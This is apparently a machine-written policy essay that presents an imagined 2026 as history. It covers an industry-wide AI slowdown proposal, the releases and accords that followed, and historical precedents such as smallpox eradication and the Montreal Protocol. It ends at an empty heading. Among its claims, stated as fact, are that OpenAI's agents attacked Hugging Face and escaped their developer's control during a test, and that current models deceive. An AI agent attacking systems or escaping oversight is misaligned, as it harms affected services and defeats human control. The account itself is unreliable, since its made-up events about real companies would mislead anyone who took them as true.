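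Neither the quiet month nor the wave settles the question. GLM-5.3 appeared after 140 days of repairs and warnings, so its effects are weak evidence of what a release in April, before that preparation, would have done. If GLM-5.3 did limited damage, the head start may be one reason. The October disclosures are also ambiguous, because a surge in reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first. A better test would compare attacks on software that Glasswing members had scanned with attacks on similar software that they had not scanned.

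It is also unclear whether the restriction slowed Zhipu by making distillation harder. Zhipu attributes GLM-5.3's hacking skills to longer training in more varied environments, which did not require access to Mythos Preview. The 140 days may therefore reflect the normal pace of Chinese development more than Anthropic's decision, although an unrestricted release would have cut that period to zero.

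This strategy suits hacking unusually well because the skill that finds a flaw also helps to repair it. Just Security warns that other dangers may need a different response. If a model could help design a virus, giving hospitals early access would not let them remove their patients' vulnerability to it the way developers can fix flaws in software.

The order in which developers reached the capability also mattered. Anthropic reached it first and chose to restrict the release. If a developer of open-weight models had been first, defenders would have received the model on the same day as attackers, and restraint by Anthropic could not have given defenders a head start.

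## The September 2026 call to slow frontier development

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it limited who could use one finished model. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all the leading developers improve their models more slowly. Leaders at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, soon rejected it. By early December the companies had agreed on audits but not on any limit to how fast they improve their models, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all released stronger ones.

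### The proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains that two developments prompted the call. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could hijack machines across the whole internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

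Amodei thinks the pause that others called for in 2023 would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could not have used the time to study such behaviour. Today's models do misbehave in these ways. Amodei argues that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels, they could greatly reduce the risk. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and protect their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

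The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
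3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Evaluators would make a joint limit easier to keep, because each company could learn whether the others were keeping it. Evaluators could also supply the evidence that Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals depends on.

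The second step is legally risky because competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wanted a waiver for these talks between competitors. The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Because laws take time, Amodei also urged companies to start setting voluntary standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

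### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei conceded that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their rivals in authoritarian countries, above all China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slowed down any more, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

We can put this in a formula. Let L be the lead in months and s the leader's new speed as a fraction of its old one. If the rival keeps up the old pace, the lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so it lasts

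T = L / (1 − s).

With a six-month lead, a leader that halves its speed is level with its rival after twelve months.

| Lead | Lasts at three-quarters speed | Lasts at half speed | Lasts if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 48 months | 24 months | 12 months |

The total delay is the same in every column. At half speed, the leader takes 12 months to make 6 months' progress, so it arrives 6 months late. At three-quarters speed, it takes 24 months to make 18 months' progress, so it also arrives 6 months late. A leader can spread the delay out or take it all at once, but it cannot delay the frontier by more than its lead without falling behind.

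This limit falls short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. In a second essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The British and American government testers' estimates for open-weight models, mostly four to eight months, suggest a similar or smaller lead. A slowdown confined to democracies could therefore gain at most about a year, and only by using up the whole lead. Amodei also wants to preserve that lead, so the plan includes tighter controls on chips, better protection against theft and measures against distillation.

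Such measures could relax the limit if followers rely on the leader's models. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its old pace and the rival slows to a larger fraction r, a lead of L months lasts L / (r − s) months. For example, if the leader drops to half speed and the rival, with less to copy, drops to 80%, a six-month lead lasts 20 months and the frontier is delayed by ten months.

The New Indian Express doubts that chip controls would end the race, citing a two-player model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In some circumstances, the leader would pause but the laggard would use the pause to catch up. The model suggests that this changes when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse,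 but not when it has fewer chips. Even so, controls that lengthen the lead would give the leader more time for safety, whatever China's motives.

### Who endorsed it

According to Berkowitz's timeline of 12 September, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

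The three men made very different commitments in these statements. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. Hassabis made no specific promise. Nobody named a speed, a date or a model they would delay.

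Musk's version would not achieve what Amodei wanted. Withholding a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can keep hacking tools from criminals, but a model kept inside a company can still help build its successor. The model can also escape its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents had done during a test.

### Zuckerberg's case for separate decisions

Zuckerberg argued that commercial and legal incentives already push developers to make their systems safe and aligned with their users, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Meta had held back Muse, its personal AI assistant, for months. In an NBC News interview covered in Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), he said that a developer that finds a problem should take whatever time it needs internally, without industry-wide coordination. He wanted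 developers to focus on understanding what users want and handling their information discreetly, and he complained that much of the public debate was "filled with doom".

In an August essay described by Nolan (2026) in *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, he also argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He presented Meta's open models as an American answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot. A pact among the leading closed-weight developers would fit badly with that aim.

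Muse's success supports part of this case. Its app reached 2.5 million downloads within about two weeks of its 8 September debut, more than Claude or SpaceXAI's Grok over the same period, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta Keeps Muse Momentum as Rivals Push New AI Models*. A delay of some months evidently did not ruin the product. Customers also have reason to avoid an assistant that leaks their messages or spends their money by mistake.

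The argument is much weaker for harm to people who are not customers. A hospital attacked with the help of an AI model cannot punish the model's developer by cancelling a subscription. The law could make the developer pay, but usually only after the damage, and only if a court can trace the harm to the developer. Meta itself had agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle American states' claims that it misled the public about its platforms' risks to children. Legal liability can therefore be costly, but it did not prevent the conduct that led to those claims.

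Developers also have commercial reasons to move quickly. Meta planned to spend $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as the year before, and needed to show investors that the money would produce revenue. A company that plans to stop when it finds a problem must also be able to recognise one. If developers make random errors in that judgement and each decides alone, the result is the unilateralist's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to continue.

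### Objections from government and critics

President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" within three days of the essay, according to The New Indian Express, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. One possible answer is that regulation often helps the companies it covers, as the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Trump refused mainly because of competition with China, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. China's state-run *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance.

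David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and outsiders could check whether they did. If they did not, he wrote, the proposal was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial pressure was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would preserve its lead, so the proposal suited the company even if Amodei's fears were sincere. That suspicion applies less to steps that Anthropic takes alone, because they give its rivals time to catch up.

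Smaller companies worried about being shut out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, responded to Amodei's second essay in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises his argument that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also asked who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. Rules limited to frontier models would not cover most start-ups today, but they could raise the cost of becoming a frontier developer. That may be an advantage for supporters of restraint, because it would limit the number of capable developers.

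Others thought Amodei asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

#### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The theory is that customers lose when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, much as they do when rivals agree to raise prices. Altman had said that safety work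 did not need to wait for an antitrust waiver. That is clearly true of precautions a company takes alone, but much less certain for a shared limit on progress.

### Releases and safety steps after the essay

On 22 September, ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, The Daily Upside reports. Meta released two new models on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 the week before, according to Geo News' *Meta unveils Muse Wonder models in fresh push into frontier AI* (2026). Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google by 18 November. Epoch AI's reports also cover the strongest models that Anthropic and OpenAI released that autumn.

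| Developer | Position on the essay | Main releases after 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the slowdown | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Claude Haiku 5.5 (early October), Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
| OpenAI | Altman endorsed it | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17 November) |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed it | Gemini 4 series, ending with Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |
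| Meta | Zuckerberg rejected it | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (12 October) |

Release dates are a poor measure of the speed of development. A model that came out ten days after the essay had almost certainly finished most of its training before the essay was published, and some releases were cheaper models below the frontier. But frontier capabilities also kept improving. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general capabilities index and was ahead of the earlier trend.

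#### The White House accord

The only joint agreement came on 29 September. Trump signed it with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

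The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The accord left open whether these steps might later become law.

The companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. These measures could make careless conduct easier to detect, but they do not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

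#### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

The embedded evaluators arrived but got less access than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote in early December that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given them the full access an employee has, because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. This weakens the step needed to verify the other steps. OpenAI also proposed safety and security standards for the industry on 21 September.

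Anthropic announced its largest steps on 30 November. It had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work, on top of dozens who had already moved. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

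The delay would last at least six weeks, and six weeks is a little less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China. The delay would be a bigger sacrifice among American companies, whose leads over each other are shorter, because six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

The timing of the pause in releases limited the commercial harm to Anthropic. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, and the company's shares had begun trading on 19 November, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Customers could keep using that model, which was among the best available. The harm will grow if rivals surpass it.

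Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation takes six months to build and all of that work stops during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow development by about 7%, and a 90-day wait by about a third. If a country with a six-month lead slowed by a third and its rival did not slow down, the lead would last about 18 months. The true effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

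### Why no common slowdown followed

*Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) argued on 13 October that Meta's progress had ended hopes of slowing frontier development. If every company but Meta slowed down, the slowdown would be only as effective as this weakest link. One commentator quoted in the article thought a single defection would force everyone else to accelerate. Meta had become a serious competitor. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on a general index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. The smaller Muse Wonder came first in a cybersecurity test by the company Vals.

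The order of events does not fit this explanation well. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models almost three weeks before Muse Wonder appeared. They already knew that Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown, so they may have acted in anticipation, but none of the endorsers had made their support conditional on Meta's. The commentator's theory also implies that Anthropic should have been speeding up a month after Meta's launch, but at that point it left its next training run until January.

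Meta's refusal would have mattered more in a long slowdown, because Meta was close enough to overtake the others quickly and their investors would have noticed. Even then, a slowdown without Meta could have been useful. Amodei was worried partly about accidents inside each company, and a company that takes more care reduces its own contribution to that risk. As in the earlier example of five equally risky developers, a slowdown that covers most of the group is worthwhile even if one stays out. Forlini's conclusion holds more clearly for a capability that Meta would release to everyone.

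Competition from China explains the American government's position better than it explains the companies' behaviour. It was Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown, and without government support the companies had neither a law nor an antitrust waiver. But by Amodei's own estimate, the lead over China was large enough to allow several months of delay, and the endorsers had used little of that time by December. Fear of falling behind China therefore cannot be the whole reason they delayed so little.

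Antitrust law has a similar weakness as an explanation. It may well have discouraged the companies from negotiating a joint limit, especially after the suit. But it did not stop any of them from slowing down alone, as Anthropic's delay shows, or from signing the White House accord eleven days after the suit.

The lack of a definition is a stronger explanation. The day after the essay, Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei wanted slower improvement, Musk expected research to continue at the same pace, and Hassabis left the details open. A company could therefore endorse the essay and release a better model two weeks later without breaking a promise. A slowdown is also hard to measure, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The first specific numbers, for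 the 14-day wait and the proposed 60 to 90 days, came eleven weeks after the endorsements.

But vagueness does not explain why companies that wanted to slow down did not set their own limits. The simplest explanation is that most of the endorsers had not planned to slow down soon. Musk almost said so. A Google executive had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to restrain, and Google then released its Gemini 4 series in quick succession. The evidence is less clear for OpenAI, which suspended some training and held back one model but released others. Anthropic delayed its next training run, but only after releasing its strongest public model.

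The record therefore best supports a combination of the last two explanations, that the endorsers supported a direction without agreeing on a speed and that most had no immediate plan to slow down. The episode is weak evidence about the weakest-link problem, because the other companies had not begun a joint slowdown for Meta to undermine.

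## How earlier agreements dealt with their least willing member

The September 2026 call for a slowdown gave reluctant developers no new reason to slow down. Some earlier agreements did better with members that could not or would not cooperate. The campaign against smallpox sent money and staff to the last countries with the disease, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined the threat of trade restrictions with payments to poorer countries. Nuclear suppliers restricted their exports, which helped slow the spread of weapons but did not stop a smuggling network. In 1974 biologists paused some genetic experiments even though no law required it.

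### Incentives and goodwill

The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must simultaneously attract members, make them comply and require a real change in behaviour. Any one of these is easy to achieve alone. For example, a treaty that requires nothing can have full membership and perfect compliance.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, required only modest emissions cuts from industrialised countries, but the United States still did not join. Canada joined and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30% above that target. The penalty for missing a target was weak because countries had to impose it on themselves. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it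 could insist on one high enough to cancel the penalty.

Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs that broke the rules of the World Trade Organization. The European Union prepared tariffs of its own on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat worked because the European Union could carry it out itself, at the expense of the United States.

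Public scrutiny of promises is a weaker device. Barrett (2016) summarises an experiment in which groups reviewed one another's pledges to a common cause. The reviews raised the groups' targets and, indirectly, their pledges, but did not increase what people contributed.

The right way to bring in the last member depends on why it is holding back. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* (2004) distinguishes two cases. In a coordination game, like Anarchia, the last country needs only reassurance that the others will do their part. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to enforce the agreement. A country may also be willing but unable to do its part, as many were with smallpox.

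### Smallpox and help for the last countries

When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign in January 1967, smallpox was endemic in 31 countries and territories and infected 10 to 15 million people a year. The disease could return from any country that still had it, so eradication depended on the country that did least. By September 1973 smallpox was endemic only in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The four Asian countries stopped transmission by the end of 1975 and Ethiopia in August 1976, but refugees had carried the virus into Somalia, where the last natural outbreak occurred in October 1977.

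Most of these countries had good reason to succeed. Barrett estimates that India gained about as much from eradication as the United States, which saved $150 million a year, and that finishing the job cost India only about $17 million extra. India had already tried alone and failed because it lacked technical and managerial skill. Ethiopia also had a weaker incentive. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that it had a mild form of the disease and that famine was a much bigger problem there. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) shows that incentives can weaken towards the end of a campaign, because a country whose neighbours have eliminated a disease is less likely to import it.

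*Lessons and Benefits* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988) reports that WHO responded by advancing cash for fuel and travel allowances, keeping a reserve of vaccine that it could send out within 48 hours, and placing experienced staff beside local teams. WHO also encouraged advisers who rarely left the capital to leave the programme. In Ethiopia, which had few roads, the teams used helicopters and local volunteers.

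The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979. Foreign donors paid a third and the affected countries paid the rest. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, as saying that these countries paid little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. The United States now recovers its contribution every 26 days, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the worldwide ratio of benefits to costs above 400 to 1. The campaign shows that a regime can nearly fail for lack of money even when its benefits far exceed its costs. An early budget passed by only two votes, and for seven years donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

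Countries also needed proof before they would stop vaccinating. Independent commissions visited 63 countries, and most governments followed the example of Indonesia, which let its visitors go anywhere, read any record and question anyone. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar purpose but less access.

#### Sharing safety methods

The closest counterpart in AI is a careful developer that gives its safety methods to a weaker one. Several companies already do this. Meta has published free models that screen for harmful requests since 2023. OpenAI released similar ones in October 2025, and Anthropic published Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, the same month. These are gifts from separate companies, and in late 2026 no organisation had WHO's role of sending staff and money to the developers that most needed them, and the White House accord had only American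 signatories.

Such help works best for a developer that is willing but unable. Moonshot may be one. It removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a precaution that remains after people download the model and that other developers could copy or improve. Zhipu is a harder case. The safeguards on its GLM-5.3 model were easy to defeat, but nobody has a reliable method to share for protecting refusal training in a downloaded model. Zhipu also promoted the model's hacking skills, and a developer that regards a capability as its selling point needs a different incentive as well as better tools.

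### The Montreal Protocol and access to markets

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators and aerosols and to clean electronics. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut production and consumption of CFCs. The reluctant countries were mostly poorer ones that used few CFCs but expected to use many more. India and China had nearly 40% of the world's population, and growth in their CFC use could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. Factories might also have moved to countries outside the treaty.

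The treaty first restricted trade with non-members. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A later ban covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could keep trading if it proved that it met the treaty's limits, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than its membership.

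South Korea's case shows how much the threat of trade restrictions mattered. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the country raised its production of ozone-depleting chemicals from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and under the treaty, the ban on trade with non-members could be extended to goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992. In 1993, experts concluded that extending the ban was impractical because the chemicals often left no detectable trace in the finished product.

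The threat was not enough for India and China, which would not join without money. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer countries, which also had ten more years to comply. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million for India and China. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The countries the fund helped have completely phased out CFCs.

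A simple example shows why the trade threat and the fund worked better together. Suppose joining costs a country 10 units, and exclusion by every other country would cost it 16 units of trade. If k is the share of its trading partners that have joined, staying out costs it 16k, so it joins when 16k is greater than 10, or when more than 62.5% of its partners are members. If a fund pays 4 of the 10 units, that threshold falls to 37.5%. Each new member raises k for the rest, so paying a few large countries to join can make the trade threat strong enough to bring in the others. With too few members, the threat is weak and nobody new joins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise find that linking trade to a shared good produces, at best, a coordination game.

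Barrett adds that members never had to carry out the threat. It was credible because carrying it out would have benefited them by keeping production from moving abroad. But the treaty let poorer countries make CFCs for longer, which helped smugglers disguise illegal shipments as legal ones. In 1997 the members agreed to require a licence for every import and export.

#### A minimum standard for AI models

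The European Union already requires developers to meet safety duties if they want to sell the largest AI models there. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American version. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he modeled it on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would pay for the new body, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rule would cover open-weight and closed-weight models from any country, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew.

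Other leaders wanted different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, like the aviation regulator, while Altman proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* found Hassabis's design reasonable but noted that he had not settled how to finance the body, whether developers could refuse it access or how it would handle secret findings.

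Hassabis wanted the body to open before the end of 2026. In early December, neither the American government's reviews nor the White House accord required a published test before sale.

Like the Montreal trade rule, a mandatory test would apply to everyone who wants to sell in the market, including foreign companies that signed nothing. The threat of exclusion would be credible because American developers would gain customers if the government excluded a rival, although that would also make the tests look like protectionism. But exclusion would be less effective against an open-weight model. Keeping South Korean goods out of foreign markets would have reduced the use of CFCs, whereas keeping an open-weight model off American cloud services would lose its developer some business but leave criminals able to download it. The rule therefore has to deter the release itself, which it can do only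 if the developer values American customers more than what it gains by publishing. Like a European fine, it would work better on a company with international customers than on one that only releases weights for download.

### Nuclear suppliers and the Khan network

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting the following year, and in 1978 they published common rules for nuclear exports. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Unlike the other regimes, it restricts sellers. If one country refuses to export a reprocessing plant but another agrees, the buyer still gets the plant, so the weak link is the supplier most willing to sell.

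In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Export rules explain only part of the difference, because military alliances, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the expense of a weapons programme also held countries back.

The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got round export controls on nuclear technology. He worked for a Dutch company on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and took the designs to Pakistan in 1975. He then bought parts from European firms, often as separate components that did not appear on the control lists. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998. By then Khan's network was also selling abroad, and it supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. It traded through Dubai and had parts made in Malaysia, which was not in the suppliers' group. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian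 officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later.

The suppliers had guarded equipment, but Khan began with information, which he could copy. He also found manufacturers outside the group once those within it became careful. The controls still helped, because building centrifuges took equipment as well as designs. Libya had been a customer for years and had Khan's designs and many of the parts, but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program.

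#### Chip controls and smuggling

Chips are the part of AI development most like nuclear equipment, because a few companies design and make the best ones and nobody can download them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The weak link is again the intermediary most willing to sell. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand such chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000.

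If all 140,000 smuggled chips were Nvidia H100s, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could perform 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is about the size of the training run for Grok-3, the largest on Epoch AI's list in 2025. In practice the chips were spread among many buyers, so this is an upper limit, but smuggling on this scale is still significant.

The supplier's government can also change its policy. On 8 December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a ring accused of smuggling $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The same day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of the chips involved, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

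Chinese developers have remained some months behind. This may be because the controls slow them down, but American companies also spend far more on research. The controls have not kept China from producing open-weight models with dangerous capabilities.

### The recombinant DNA pause

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different species. That July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

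No law required anyone to comply with the pause, but there were no known breaches. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

Any laboratory with the technique was a potential weak link, but there were few of them. The scientists knew one another, depended on the same funders and journals, and had little money to gain by moving first. The pause was also narrow and lasted only about seven months. But Genentech, an early biotechnology company, began in 1976, and several groups competed to clone the gene for insulin. In 1977, only two years after Asilomar, one of the groups, at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules by using a piece of carrier DNA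 before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. The scientists destroyed the results and started again.

AI companies face much stronger commercial pressure. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, in Homeland Security News Wire, observes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. Its example is Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max as it tried to catch up with Airbus.

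#### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to begin with shared principles. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

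As described so far, the Compact would mainly record goodwill, because a country that ignored it would lose nothing. But agreements on principles can lead to stronger ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs and committed governments mainly to research and cooperation. It also set out how they would negotiate later agreements, and the Montreal Protocol followed within 30 months. The climate convention of 1992 had a similar form and led to the Kyoto Protocol. Whether the Compact matters will depend on what governments later attach to it, such as access to markets or chips.

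### Compute limits that have to fall

The most detailed treaty proposal came in November 2025 from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to operate in a registered facility, where inspectors could check its use. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. It still did not exist in December 2026, when the American government opposed even a slowdown.

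Better algorithms would make a fixed limit of this kind less effective every year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes R FLOP to train today, the treaty forbids runs above M, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year. After t years the capability takes R/aᵗ, so a permitted run is enough after

t = log(R/M) / log a

years. The table assumes that R is 10²⁶ and M is 10²⁴, and uses three rates from the range of estimates for algorithmic progress.

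| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a permitted run is enough | Limit that would keep the original margin after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 10²² FLOP |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The same process weakens chip controls. If the same result takes a tenth of the compute, a smuggler has to deliver only a tenth as many chips. Cheaper chips do not affect a limit measured in FLOP, but they let more organisations reach it. The MIRI researchers would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. That would slow the weakening of the controls, but a ban on research is harder to enforce than one on large data centres.

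The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent for lowering a limit. Its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by an "adjustment", which binds all of them six months after they adopt it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By late 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, but only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 one. If an AI treaty needed fresh ratification for every reduction, fewer countries would probably ratify each one, and at a tenfold rate the treaty would need a large reduction every year.

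### Where the comparisons fail

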